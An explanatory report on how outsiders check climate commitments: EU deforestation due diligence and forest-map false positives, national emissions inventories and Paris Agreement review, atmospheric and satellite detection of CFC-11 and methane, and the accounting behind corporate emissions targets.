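Outsiders checking a voluntary pledge have to trace cleared land to a company. The EU Deforestation Regulation, adopted in 2023, instead requires companies to trace their goods to the land where they were produced. A company may not sell goods in the EU if it lacks the records to trace them.

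The regulation covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soy and wood, along with many products made from them. Goods must come from land that nobody has deforested since the cut-off, and farmers must have produced them legally. The company that first places them on the EU market, usually the importer, has to take these steps:

- collect the coordinates of every plot where the commodity grew, with an outline for plots above 4 hectares. For cattle, this means the location of every property where the animals lived, including the birth ranch;
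- assess the risk that any plot breaks the rules, and reduce the risk if it is more than negligible, for example by getting more documents or sending an auditor;
- file a due-diligence statement in an EU database, which issues a reference number for customs.

Beef importers therefore need records that most slaughterhouses lack. Bulk traders have more flexibility because they may declare more plots than their goods came from, which the European Commission's *Simplification review on the Regulation (EU) 2023/1115* (2026) calls "declaration in excess". For example, an importer whose cargo holds soy from 40 of the 200 farms that filled a silo can declare all 200, as long as all 200 comply. This allows for mixing, but the declaration doesn't identify which farms supplied the cargo.

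The Commission sorts countries into low, standard and high risk. Its first list, from May 2025, put only Belarus, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia in the high-risk class. Brazil and Indonesia are standard risk. Companies that import from low-risk countries can skip the risk assessment unless they have reason for concern. Each year, national authorities must inspect at least 1% of the operators that source from low-risk countries, 3% for standard risk and 9% for high risk.

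Authorities can confiscate the goods and the revenue from them, exclude the company from public contracts for up to a year and, in serious cases, ban it from selling the products. Each member state must also set its maximum fine at 4% or more of the company's annual EU turnover. If authorities only made random checks at the minimum rate, the fine would be a weak deterrent. An importer with a 3% chance of inspection and a 4% fine would have an expected fine of 0.12% of turnover, even if inspectors found every violation in the goods they checked. Authorities can raise the chance of catching violations by targeting suspicious shipments, and a company that loses its goods or its access to the market loses much more than the fine.

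The regulation covers only goods bound for the EU. A Brazilian slaughterhouse can sell beef from its traceable cattle to the EU and the rest in Brazil, where most Brazilian beef is already sold. The Commission expects the regulation to prevent 208,000 hectares of deforestation a year, about 5% of the more than 4 million hectares a year that it attributes to the seven regulated commodities between 2015 and 2020.

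### Two postponements and a simplification

The rules were due to apply from 30 December 2024. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, postponed them by a year in December 2024 and by another year in December 2025. They now apply from 30 December 2026, or from 30 June 2027 for most micro and small operators.

The 2025 amendment also reduced the paperwork. Originally, large companies further down the supply chain had to file their own statements. Now only the company that first places the goods on the market has to file one, and its direct customers keep the reference number. Small farmers and foresters in low-risk countries file a single simplified declaration, in some cases with a postal address instead of coordinates. The Commission estimates that all the simplifications since 2024 will cut annual compliance costs by about 75%.

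The Commission reviewed the regulation in May 2026 and decided against further changes to the basic text. In July it changed the product list, as EUbusiness reported in *Brussels adopts implementation measures for EU's Deforestation Regulation* (2026). Instant coffee, some palm oil derivatives and frozen cattle tongues join the list from 30 December 2027. Hides and leather come off it, so a tannery can sell them to the EU without the full history required for meat from the same animal. In *EUDR nearing completion* (2026), the law firm CMS expected the new list to take effect in December, after a two-month review by Parliament and the Council.

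The start date has not changed so far this autumn. Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test as palm oil giants risk violations* (2026) still gave it as 30 December when it was published on 30 October, and Defra's policy paper, updated on 11 November, still provides for the regulation to apply in Northern Ireland. Member states have held voluntary trial inspections, but no authority has yet penalised anyone under these rules.

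Companies and governments began preparing before the rules applied. Global Canopy's *Data points to EU forest law spurring action on key supply chains* reports that the number of companies publishing evidence of traceability rose in 2025 for eight of the nine commodities in the Forest 500, and that more than a quarter of companies reported an action they had not reported the year before. Global Canopy credits the regulation, which is plausible, but only 68 of the 500 companies cite it in public documents about deforestation. Companies that expect inspections may also publish more while still buying from the same farms. The Commission's review mentions more concrete changes, such as a Ghanaian system that has mapped thousands of cocoa farms and links them to export records.

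### How accurate the forest maps are

An importer or inspector can check a coffee plot by laying its coordinates over a map of forest at the end of 2020. If the map shows forest where coffee grows now, someone seems to have cleared the forest since. But if the map showed old coffee bushes under shade trees as forest, the check will wrongly indicate deforestation.

The regulation doesn't prescribe a forest map. In *Assessing the Suitability of Available Global Forest Maps as Reference Tools*, Freitas Beyer, Köthke and Lippe (2025) compared 21 public maps with the regulation's requirements and judged eight suitable, though most didn't meet every requirement. Lippe told Mongabay that a company and an inspector using different maps could reach different conclusions about the same plot.

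The Commission's map, GFC2020, divides the world into squares 10 metres across. Bourgoin and colleagues tested its second version at about 21,600 locations, where experts had used detailed satellite images to decide whether the land was forest. The map was right for 91% of the area. Of the land it showed as forest, 18% was something else, which can lead to false positives. This share ranged from 12.5% in Asia to 24.6% in Africa. The map also omitted 8% of the real forest worldwide and a quarter of it in Oceania. Farmers could clear trees in the omitted areas without triggering a flag. The experts also made some errors, since a separate group that re-examined 4,000 of the locations agreed with them on only 92.8%.

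To judge how likely a lawful farm is to get a false flag, an inspector needs to know how often the map shows farmland as forest. None of these numbers measures that, and the overall accuracy includes deserts and city centres, which are easy to classify. The error rate depends heavily on the crop. Pasture and soy fields look quite different from forest, but much of the world's coffee, cocoa and rubber grows under or among other trees.

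Van Noordwijk and colleagues compared an earlier version of the Commission's map with a 2010 land-use map of Indonesia based on extensive fieldwork. The Commission's map showed 43% of the land under tree crops as forest, and 63% of the land under agroforests, where crops grow among other trees. Some of that land may have changed in the ten years between the maps, but probably not enough to explain the mismatch. In Mexico, Lippe's team found that maps flagged three-quarters of 600 coffee plots, many of them decades old (Mongabay's *Researchers find concerning gaps in global maps used for EUDR compliance*, 2025).

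The Commission's map did better in a test on Brazilian coffee farms. ICE's *Comparing Forest Maps for EUDR at Farm Level* found that the map missed 1% of non-compliant farms and wrongly classed 14% of compliant ones as non-compliant. The map from MapBiomas, a Brazilian mapping project, missed 65% of the non-compliant farms. ICE sells a compliance service based on a competing map that ranked best in the test, so the ranking needs independent confirmation.

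The Commission has since published a third version. Bourgoin, Verhegghen and colleagues (2026), in *Methodology, Accuracy Assessment and Comparison*, report that it is more accurate and that its global forest area is very close to the FAO's. The second version's total was 9.5% higher than the FAO's.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a fairly accurate map produces mostly false positives when breaches are rare. In a hypothetical case, farmers cleared 1% of one million plots after the cut-off. The map flags 90% of those 10,000 plots and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990,000. That makes 9,000 correct flags and 49,500 wrong ones, so about 15% of the flagged plots are real breaches.

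A second check on the flagged plots can remove most of the false flags if its errors are independent of the map's. With the same error rates as the map, it would confirm 8,100 of the 9,000 real breaches and only 2,475 of the 49,500 false flags, so 77% of the remaining flags would be correct. It would also miss the other 900 real breaches.

| Invented case, one million plots | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share correct | Breaches missed |
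|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map alone | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% | 1,000 |
| Map, then an independent check | 8,100 | 2,475 | 77% | 1,900 |
| Map, then a similar map that repeats 80% of the false flags | 8,100 | 39,600 | 17% | 1,900 |
| Map alone, with 43% of lawful plots flagged | 9,000 | 425,700 | 2% | 1,000 |

A second satellite map may add little, because many maps use the same underlying data and have the same problems with shade trees. National maps can be more accurate. ConfectioneryNews' *Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire's cocoa maps more accurate than global datasets* (2025) reports that an assessment by the World Cocoa Foundation (an industry group) and a crop research alliance favoured the two countries' own maps.

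Evidence from the ground is more independent. Van Noordwijk and colleagues list some that an importer could use: trunk thickness, which shows whether a grower planted before 2021; the absence of fresh stumps and charcoal; dated photographs; land-tax records; and neighbours' testimony. In the invented case, inspectors would have to check 58,500 flagged plots instead of a million. That is still a lot of visits, so they would have to settle most cases from land records and photographs.

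Large shipments are more likely to be wrongly flagged, because one bad plot is enough to block a cargo. Van Noordwijk and colleagues calculate that a lawful shipment from ten plots has an 80% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.85¹⁰) if the map is right about each plot 85% of the time and the errors are independent. With the 5% error rate of the invented case, the chance is still 40%. Errors on neighbouring farms are probably correlated, which would lower both figures for coffee from a single village. But one statement can list up to a thousand plots, and importers add to the risk when they declare extra plots to cover a mixed cargo.

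Importers can avoid the trouble by buying from a few large plantations. Lippe called this outcome "perverse", because it would shut out smallholders who had cleared nothing. Like other false positives, it would weaken the incentive to comply.

An exporter can submit the coordinates of someone else's farm, and better maps will not prevent this. Van Noordwijk and colleagues suspect that the easiest fraud would be to reuse coordinates that the authorities have already accepted. An inspector could catch this by adding up all the coffee that importers attribute to a plot and comparing the total with what the plot can grow. Laboratory tests can also help, because a crop's chemical and isotopic composition can indicate the region it came from, though not the farm.

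## National greenhouse gas inventories and the measurements that test them

Cleared land stays visible from space for years, but carbon dioxide from a power station is invisible and soon mixes with emissions from other sources. Governments therefore calculate most of their emissions from statistics and compile an emissions inventory, which lists the greenhouse gases a country released each year by source. Because the government that made the climate pledge also compiles the inventory, outsiders mostly check its method and arithmetic. For some gases, they can also compare the reported emissions with measurements of the atmosphere.

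### How a country calculates its emissions

Countries follow guidelines from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific panel on climate. The basic equation is

emissions = activity data × emission factor

Activity data record how much of something happened, such as tonnes of coal burned. The emission factor is the amount of gas each unit of that activity is assumed to release. With the IPCC's default values, burning a tonne of ordinary bituminous coal releases about 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a country that burns 10 million tonnes reports about 24 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. This factor is quite reliable because nearly all the carbon in the coal ends up in the air.

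Methane from cows is harder to estimate. The IPCC offers three tiers of method, and a country is supposed to use the higher ones for its largest sources. In tier 1, it multiplies the number of animals by a default factor. The 2006 guidelines give 117 kilograms of methane a year for a dairy cow in Western Europe, so the estimate for a million cows is 117,000 tonnes. In tier 2, the country calculates its own factor from the weight, feed and milk yield of its animals. Tier 3 uses detailed models or direct measurements. A new feed that makes cows emit less doesn't change a tier 1 estimate, because only the number of cows affects the result.

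To add different gases together, the country converts each into carbon dioxide equivalent using its global warming potential, which is the warming a tonne of the gas causes over a set period relative to a tonne of carbon dioxide. Reports under the Paris Agreement use a period of 100 years, over which methane counts 28 times as much as carbon dioxide, so the million cows add about 3.3 million tonnes to the national total. Over 20 years, methane counts more than 80 times as much because most of it leaves the air within a couple of decades, so the same cows would add more to the total.

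When a country improves its data or method, it has to recalculate the earlier years as well. Otherwise, a better emission factor introduced in 2024 would look like a sudden change in emissions. Because of these recalculations, the figures for past years are never quite final, and a target of 40% below 1990 emissions changes whenever the 1990 estimate is revised.

### How the errors combine

The IPCC expresses uncertainty as half the width of the 95% confidence range, as a percentage of the estimate. Its simplest method, which the GHG Management Institute summarises, treats the errors in activity and factor as independent and combines them as

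*U* = √(*U*ₐ² + *U*_f²)

where *U*ₐ is the uncertainty of the activity data and *U*_f that of the emission factor. For a fuel with 5% on the activity and 2% on the factor, the result is √29, or about 5.4%. For a source with 10% and 40%, it is √1,700, or about 41%. The larger error dominates. Halving the activity error in the second case to 5% only brings the total down to 40%, while halving the factor error to 20% brings it down to 22%.

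The same logic applies when a country adds up its sources. Suppose the fuel accounts for 100 million tonnes and the second source for 10 million. Their uncertainties are 5.4 and 4.1 million tonnes, which combine to 6.8 million, or 6.2% of the 110 million total. The second source contributes 9% of the emissions but more than a third of the variance.

The method assumes that errors follow a normal distribution, and it works poorly when errors are correlated between datasets or from year to year. It also leaves out some errors altogether. *Uncertainties*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's guidance for inventory compilers, warns that statistics cannot deal with errors caused by inaccurate definitions or overlooked emission sources.

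When errors are correlated across years, though, a trend can be more certain than the level in any one year. Suppose a country's herd falls from 1 million dairy cows to 800,000, and the true emission factor per cow is 40% higher than the one it uses. The country reports a fall from 117,000 tonnes of methane to 93,600, when the real fall is from 163,800 to 131,040. Both reported levels are far too low, but the reported cut of 20% is correct because the same proportional error applies to both years and cancels out.

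The IPCC's simple method assumes by default that errors in the emission factor persist from year to year and errors in the activity data don't. If the uncertainty is 10% for the activity data and 40% for the emission factor, a 20% fall in emissions has an uncertainty of about 11 percentage points. If the factor's error were independent each year, the uncertainty would be about 47 points, and nobody could tell whether emissions had fallen. Persistent errors therefore make it easier to check national pledges, most of which are for a percentage cut.

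The errors cancel only if the true factor stays the same. If it changes, the calculated trend can be as wrong as the level. For example, an inventory that multiplies kilometres of pipe by a fixed factor will show no change in emissions if a gas company repairs half its leaks or stops doing maintenance.

### Reporting and review under the Paris Agreement

Every two years, each country must submit a transparency report that contains its inventory and describes its progress towards its own target. Developed countries also file inventories annually. The least developed countries and small island states may report at their discretion, according to the UN climate secretariat's page *Second Biennial Transparency Reports*.

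The first reports were due at the end of 2024. By 17 November 2026, 140 of the agreement's 194 parties had submitted one, according to the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft text from the COP31 climate conference in Antalya. Governments failed to agree on the decision, as the UN's climate chief confirmed in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* (Stiell, 2026), but their disagreement was not about these counts. The second reports are due on 31 December 2026.

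National emissions figures arrive late. UNFCCC's *2025 Synthesis Report of Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025) drew on more than 100 first reports from countries responsible for about 75% of global emissions in 2020, and their data ran only to 2022. By contrast, INPE publishes its estimate of Amazon clearing within about three months.

A team of experts then reviews each report. The reviewers check whether the country followed the rules, ask it questions and recommend improvements, but they aren't allowed to judge whether its target is adequate. They can notice an implausible emission factor or a missing source, but they don't visit power stations to measure emissions. *Country reviews strengthen global climate transparency* (EnviroNews Nigeria, 2026) reports that reviewers had completed 112 reviews by mid-November 2026, up from 50 at the end of 2025.

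After the review, countries answer questions from one another in public. At the June 2026 session, 25 parties put 148 questions to the 37 presenting, an average of four per presenter, and about half the questions were on national plans and policies for cutting emissions (UNFCCC's *Record number of countries present climate progress through transparency reports* (2026)). Eighty parties had gone through the process by November.

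### What the compliance committee may do

The Paris Agreement's compliance committee of 12 experts can open a case on its own initiative if a country fails to submit a climate plan or mandatory report or skips the public questioning, or if a developed country fails to file required information on climate finance. With a country's consent, it can also take up significant and persistent inconsistencies in the country's reporting. The committee then talks to the government, helps it find money or expertise, recommends an action plan or publishes a finding that a required document is missing.

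The committee cannot open a case on the grounds that a country missed its target. Its rules bar it from addressing the content of plans and reports, so a government that files on time and honestly reports that its emissions rose has met every obligation the committee can examine.

The Paris Agreement's compliance committee, which describes itself as "non-adversarial and non-punitive", opened 208 cases in 2025, mostly because governments had not submitted new climate plans or first transparency reports. It followed up with letters, reminders and consultations. By July 2026, 105 parties had met their mandatory reporting requirements and 14 had not, according to the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026). The number of parties with new climate plans reached 149 that month and 167 by November. The letters may have helped, but many governments also wanted to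 have a plan ready for the annual summits.

Under the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, a country that exceeded its emissions limit had to make up the excess in the next period, plus a 30% penalty. Canada was far above its limit when it announced in 2011 that it would withdraw, and it never made up the excess. Governments drafting the Paris Agreement wanted every large emitter to join, so they accepted weak enforcement.

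### Testing an inventory against the air

Scientists can estimate emissions without using the government's statistics. They place instruments on towers and coasts to record the concentration of a gas many times a day, and use a weather model to trace where each sample of air came from. If concentrations rise whenever the wind has crossed a certain region, that region is probably a source. They then calculate the pattern of emissions that best fits all the readings. Researchers call this an inversion because it works back from the effect to the cause.

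The United Kingdom has compared its inventory with atmospheric measurements for years and publishes the results. The clearest discrepancy was in hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a family of refrigerant gases. Alistair Manning of the Met Office and colleagues reported in 2021 that HFC emissions estimated from these measurements averaged 73% of the inventory figure (range 62% to 83%) between 2008 and 2018, a difference of 4.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year.

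The inventory therefore overstated emissions, whereas a government trying to look good would be expected to understate them. In an earlier study of HFC-134a, the most common of these gases, Daniel Say and colleagues found that by 2010 the inventory figure was almost twice the measured one. They suspected that the cause was the inventory's assumptions about car air conditioning, particularly how often garages refill it. Checking the inventory's arithmetic would not have revealed such an error. The measurements also supported a claim of progress, showing that UK HFC emissions in 2020 were 35% below the average for 2009 to 2012.

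In the United States, by contrast, the official inventory was too low. Ramón Alvarez and colleagues combined measurements at oil and gas sites with aircraft surveys and estimated in 2018 that the industry had emitted 13 million tonnes of methane in 2015, about 60% more than the inventory showed. They thought the inventory's methods missed emissions from equipment operating abnormally, such as a tank with a hatch stuck open.

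Inversions are much weaker for carbon dioxide, the gas that matters most. Plants and soils absorb and release far more of it than people emit, so a country's emissions from burning fuel are hard to pick out. This weakness matters less because those emissions have the smallest calculated error in the inventory. Air measurements are most useful for gases with few natural sources and unreliable statistics, where they have exposed a serious breach of a treaty.

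### The CFC-11 case

CFC-11 is an industrial gas that manufacturers once used to make refrigerators and insulating foam. It destroys ozone and also warms the climate. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, required all countries to stop producing it by 2010, apart from minor exemptions. Governments report their own production, and by their account it had been close to zero since 2006.

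Old foam and appliances still leak CFC-11, but scientists expected its atmospheric concentration to keep falling as these stocks ran down. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%.

A change in atmospheric circulation or faster demolition of old buildings could also have slowed the decline. But the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown, which pointed to a new source in the north. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, high readings of CFC-11 also coincided with high readings of other pollutants that commonly come from eastern Asia. The researchers concluded that somebody was probably making the gas again, but they could not identify who.

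That summer the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, became the first to identify companies using CFC-11. It contacted Chinese foam makers, and 18 companies in 10 provinces acknowledged using the chemical, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives and made good foam.

A year later, Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues traced much of the increase using two stations downwind of China, at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma. Since 2012, the pollution spikes recorded there when air arrived from eastern China had grown. Using inversions, they estimated that the region's annual emissions rose by about 7,000 tonnes, give or take 3,000, between 2008–2012 and 2014–2017, mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The region's rise explained at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. The rest remained unexplained, partly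 because much of the world has no station close enough to detect regional emissions.

China's government inspected foam makers and reported closing illegal production sites. Emissions then fell, according to two 2021 papers in *Nature*. Montzka and colleagues found that global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, close to the 2008–2012 average. Sunyoung Park and colleagues found that eastern China's emissions fell to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, about 10,000 tonnes less than in 2014–2017.

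Detection probably helped stop the cheating. But Park and colleagues also found that two related gases, which can escape when factories make CFC-11, had declined one to two years earlier, so production may have started to fall before the first paper appeared.

Conditions for verification were unusually good in this case. CFC-11 has no natural source, and the treaty allowed almost no new production, so a rise in emissions beyond what old stocks could explain was strong evidence of a breach. Two stations also happened to be in the right place to detect the emissions. Even so, the readings traced them only to a region, so China's government had to find the producers, which it had the power to shut down.

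### How satellites see methane

Methane causes about a third of current warming. The UN Environment Programme's *An Eye on Methane 2024* (2024) found that generic emission factors underestimate oil and gas companies' methane emissions. *An audit from orbit* (2026), from Harvard's Salata Institute, reports that satellite data suggest some countries miscount their methane.

Methane absorbs sunlight at particular infrared wavelengths. A satellite measures the sunlight that the ground reflects, and where those wavelengths are unusually faint, there is extra methane between the ground and the instrument. Analysts outline the plume, add up the extra methane in all its pixels and estimate how quickly the wind is carrying it away:

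emission rate = wind speed × extra mass ÷ plume length

If a plume contains 1,000 kilograms of extra methane and is 2 kilometres long, a wind of 3 metres per second implies an emission rate of 1.5 kilograms per second, or 5.4 tonnes an hour. If the wind was 2 metres per second, the rate is 3.6 tonnes an hour. Analysts usually take the wind speed from a weather model because few well sites have an anemometer they can consult, and the wind speed is often the largest source of error in the estimate.

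The approximate detection limits depend on the instrument and on conditions such as the brightness of the ground.

| Type of satellite | Example | Strength | Smallest source it can usually detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-area mapper | TROPOMI | Covers the globe daily, in pixels several kilometres across | About 10 tonnes an hour |
| General land imager | Sentinel-2, Landsat | Returns every few days with sharp images | One to several tonnes an hour |
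| Specialised methane or hyperspectral imager | GHGSat, Carbon Mapper, EnMAP | Pinpoints the equipment that is leaking | From about 100 kilograms an hour |

UNEP's *An Eye on Methane 2025* (2025) gives 100 kilograms an hour as the general limit for satellite detection and notes that most satellites pass over at around noon. A valve that leaks 20 kilograms an hour goes unseen, as does a tank that operators vent at night. Cloud also blocks the view. A single image doesn't show how long a leak lasts, so the total released remains uncertain. A leak of 5.4 tonnes an hour releases about 130 tonnes if it lasts a day and 47,000 if it lasts a year.

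The large leaks that satellites see in detail cause a minority of global methane emissions, a UNEP scientist told Eos, a science magazine. Adding up the plumes satellites detect therefore cannot replace an inventory. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American environmental group, launched MethaneSAT through a subsidiary in 2024 to fill part of this gap by measuring total emissions across whole oil and gas regions, including the many small sources. Its operators lost contact with it in June 2025 and could not recover it. The loss hurt the ability to test regional totals more than it hurt UNEP's alerts, which continued because they draw on 17 other satellites. UNEP still uses MethaneSAT's archive.

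Companies are also measuring more. By 2026, 163 companies producing 43% of the world's oil and gas had joined UNEP's voluntary reporting scheme. The Queenslander's *Gas industry urged to pull ’emergency brake’ on warming* (2026) reports that they declared about 2.5 million tonnes of methane, more than two-thirds of it calculated from detailed measurements.

That total is surprisingly small. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the whole industry emits roughly 80 million tonnes a year, so companies with 43% of the output report about 3% of the methane. UNEP's 2024 report gives three explanations for a similar gap: generic emission factors that are too low, sites that members had not yet reported, and members whose facilities may be cleaner than average. Measurement should gradually remove the first problem, but it won't reveal anything about companies that don't join.

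### Alerts and answers

UNEP uses its Methane Alert and Response System, launched in 2023, to notify governments and companies of large methane plumes. Software screens satellite images, analysts check what it finds, and UNEP writes to an official the government has nominated. An alert counts as answered if someone investigates and sends information back.

| UNEP report | Alerts sent so far | Share answered |
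|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | More than 1,200 | Just over 1% |
| October 2025 | More than 3,500 | About 12% |
| June 2026 | More than 5,000 | 13% |

The rates aren't perfectly comparable, since UNEP switched in 2025 from sending an alert for each plume to sending one for each source. As of October 2025, alerts about more than 900 sources had received no reply.

A response to an alert does not always mean that the leak has been repaired. UNEP had confirmed 25 cases of reduced emissions by October 2025. By COP31 the count had reached 46 large sources in 13 countries, according to Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026). Some of the repairs were simple. In Libya, strong wind had blown out a flare, the flame that burns off unwanted gas, and the operator relit it about four hours later. Workers in Kazakhstan used soap foam to find a leaking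 valve. In Algeria, an alert led to the repair of a leak that had lasted for decades. UNEP (2026) compares the near-term climate effect of that repair to taking half a million cars off the road each year.

UNEP wants countries to answer 80% of alerts by 2030, and so far only 10 do. Its executive director, Inger Andersen, said that failing to act is a choice now that near-real-time images are available.

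She is partly right. In terms of the deterrence inequality, the alerts have made detection of large leaks much more likely, but the penalty for ignoring an alert is close to zero. The gain from ignoring one is often small too, because many fixes are cheap and an operator can sell the gas it saves. Roughly seven in eight alerts still go unanswered, which suggests that visibility alone has little effect on many operators, even when compliance costs them little.

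However, the response rate reflects more than indifference. It rose from 1% to 12% in less than a year without any new penalty. UNEP credits the rise partly to closer contact with governments. It also made the alerts clearer, so some governments and operators probably failed to reply early on because nobody knew whose job it was. A few operators may fix leaks without replying. UNEP also told the magazine New Energy World that low rates in some countries point to technical barriers. Missing equipment can't be the whole explanation, though, because Yemen lacks methane detectors and has answered every alert.

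The alerts also don't show that anyone broke a promise. More than 150 countries support the Global Methane Pledge, a 2021 promise to cut methane emissions by 30% from 2020 levels by 2030. But the target is collective, with no share for each country and no limit for any well or pipeline, so a government can ignore every alert without breaching the pledge.

Argentina comes closer to enforcement. Its provinces own the oil and gas in the ground, and their officials have answered every alert. After an alert in Neuquén, inspectors visited the site and found that the operator had been releasing unburned gas, contrary to its first account. The authorities pressed the operator to explain, and it promised maintenance. Since 2024, satellites have detected a flame there and no more plumes. The operator had to answer to officials with power over it, as well as respond to the satellite evidence.

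The EU's methane regulation, as adopted in 2024, requires oil, gas and coal operators to measure their emissions instead of relying on generic emission factors. Oil and gas operators must also search for leaks regularly, attempt to repair any leak within five days of finding it and normally finish the repair within 30. The regulation bans routine venting and flaring. Fines for breaking its rules can reach 20% of annual turnover.

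The EU imports much of its oil and gas, so the regulation covers importers as well. Under the adopted timetable, importers must show from January 2027 that producers under new contracts measure and report their methane emissions to an equivalent standard. They must report the methane intensity of production from August 2028, and that intensity must not exceed a set maximum from August 2030. Gas from many wells mixes in a pipeline, much as soy from many farms mixes in a silo, so importers will have similar difficulty tracing it to its source.

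The United States is moving in the opposite direction. Its Super Emitter Program, adopted in 2024, lets approved outside groups report large methane releases to the Environmental Protection Agency. Once the agency notifies an operator, the operator must begin investigating within five days. In October 2026 the agency announced that it would propose rescinding the programme, according to Spark Climate Solutions' *Methane Action Needs Coordination Now More Than Ever*. Rescinding it would end the programme's requirement that operators investigate, although satellites would still detect the plumes over Texas.

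## Company emissions targets

A company's climate target resembles an AI developer's safety pledge more than a country's climate plan does, because the company usually chooses the target, calculates the result and decides whether to publish it. Such targets are now normal for large firms. *Emission Impossible* (Jones, 2026) reports that 84% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US listed companies, disclosed a climate target in 2025, compared with 34% in the broader Russell 3000 index. *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* (Net Zero Tracker, 2026) reports that 1,246 of the 1,957 listed companies it follows worldwide have net-zero targets, but only 11% of those companies meet all seven of its minimum criteria for a credible target.

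### What a company counts

Most companies calculate their emissions under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a voluntary accounting standard. As in a national inventory, they mostly multiply activity data by emission factors. The standard sorts emissions into three scopes, which Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) defines as follows:

- scope 1 covers sources the company owns or controls, such as its boilers and lorries;
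- scope 2 covers the electricity, steam, heating and cooling it buys;
- scope 3 covers all other indirect emissions from sources it doesn't own or control, from its suppliers' factories to its customers' use of the product.

A carmaker's scope 3 emissions include those from making the steel it buys and burning petrol in the cars it sells. They are far larger than its scope 1 and 2 emissions combined, so a target that covers only scopes 1 and 2 leaves out most of its footprint. Scope 3 is also the hardest to check, because the company has to rely on suppliers' data or industry averages.

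A target also needs a base year to measure the cut from. Suppose a company emitted 100,000 tonnes in 2019 and promised to cut that by 30%. If it then sells a plant that emitted 30,000 tonnes, it appears to have met its target, although the plant still emits as much as before under its new owner. Companies following the Protocol are supposed to restate the base year after a significant sale or purchase, which here lowers the base to 70,000 tonnes and the reported cut to zero. But each company sets its own threshold for significance.

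Some companies target emissions per unit of output or sales (an intensity target) instead of total emissions (an absolute target). A cement maker that cuts its emissions per tonne by 20% while producing 50% more cement meets a 20% intensity target, even though its total emissions rise by 20%.

Companies can also buy offsets, which are credits for emissions that somebody else has avoided or removed. The Protocol keeps offsets separate from the three scopes, so buying them doesn't lower a company's reported emissions. A company that calls itself "carbon neutral" may have subtracted offsets from its reported total.

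### Two correct answers for the same electricity

Suppose a factory uses 100 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, on a grid that emits 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. The location-based method applies the grid's average:

100,000,000 kWh × 0.4 kg = 40,000,000 kg, or 40,000 tonnes

The market-based method instead uses the emissions of the electricity the company has contracted to buy. In many countries a wind or solar farm receives a certificate for each megawatt-hour it generates and can sell the certificate separately from the power. If the company buys 100,000 certificates, it can report zero emissions for its electricity, even though the factory still runs on the same grid power.

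The Protocol requires companies in such markets to report both figures, but a company can base its target on the lower one. If the factory also emits 10,000 tonnes from its own boilers, its total is 50,000 tonnes before it buys certificates. Buying them cuts the market-based total by 80%, to 10,000 tonnes, but leaves the location-based total unchanged. Both calculations follow the standard, so an outsider checking the arithmetic will find no error in either.

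Renewable energy certificates reduce real emissions only if demand for them leads someone to build renewable generation that would not otherwise exist. A certificate from an old hydroelectric dam probably has no such effect. Anders Bjørn and colleagues estimated in *Nature Climate Change* in 2022 that 42% of the scope 2 cuts promised by companies with validated targets would not be real if those companies kept using certificates as they had.

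Timing is another weakness. A factory that runs day and night can match its annual use with certificates from solar farms, which generate nothing at night. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), a charity whose subsidiary validates companies' targets, considered requiring large electricity users to match their consumption hour by hour. According to *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0* (Hans and Mooldijk, 2026), the final standard of June 2026 only requires them to report how much of their consumption they match hourly. The GHG Protocol (2024) has set out options for revising both electricity methods.

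### Assurance and who pays for it

Many companies hire an accounting or engineering firm to give an opinion on their emissions figures, a service known as assurance. For limited assurance, the firm mostly questions staff and looks for implausible numbers, then states that it found nothing to suggest a material error. Reasonable assurance is closer to a financial audit. The firm tests records and internal controls in more depth, for instance by tracing a sample of electricity readings back to the bills, and gives an opinion that the figures are materially correct.

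The assurer checks whether the company applied its chosen method properly, and doesn't normally measure gas at a chimney. It could therefore approve either 40,000 tonnes or zero for the same factory, depending on the method. A favourable opinion on this year's emissions also doesn't mean that the company is on course for its target.

A company usually chooses and pays its own assurer, which wants to be hired again. There is little research on how assurance changes reported greenhouse gas figures, but an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat gives reason to worry about this arrangement. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 that auditors hired by the factories they audited often recorded pollution just below the legal limit. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some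 of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant, and the factories in the group reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so payment alone may not explain the result. It also concerned measured pollution, and repeating a measurement can expose a false reading more easily than rechecking a spreadsheet can expose a false greenhouse gas figure.

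### What happened to targets for 2020

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) is the most thorough study of expired company targets. It covers 1,041 firms with targets ending in 2020, identified from their answers to CDP, a non-profit that runs the largest climate disclosure survey. The firms emitted 2.5 billion tonnes of scope 1 greenhouse gases that year, about 5% of the global total. The study includes only targets that ran for more than three years and covered more than 80% of a firm's scope 1 or scope 2 emissions. The average target was a cut of about 24%.

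The researchers classed a target as met if the firm reported full progress or described the target as achieved. They classed it as missed if the firm was still reporting on it in 2021 and had fallen short, and as disappeared if the firm stopped reporting on it before 2021 without having achieved it.

| | Met | Missed | Disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 633 | 88 | 320 |
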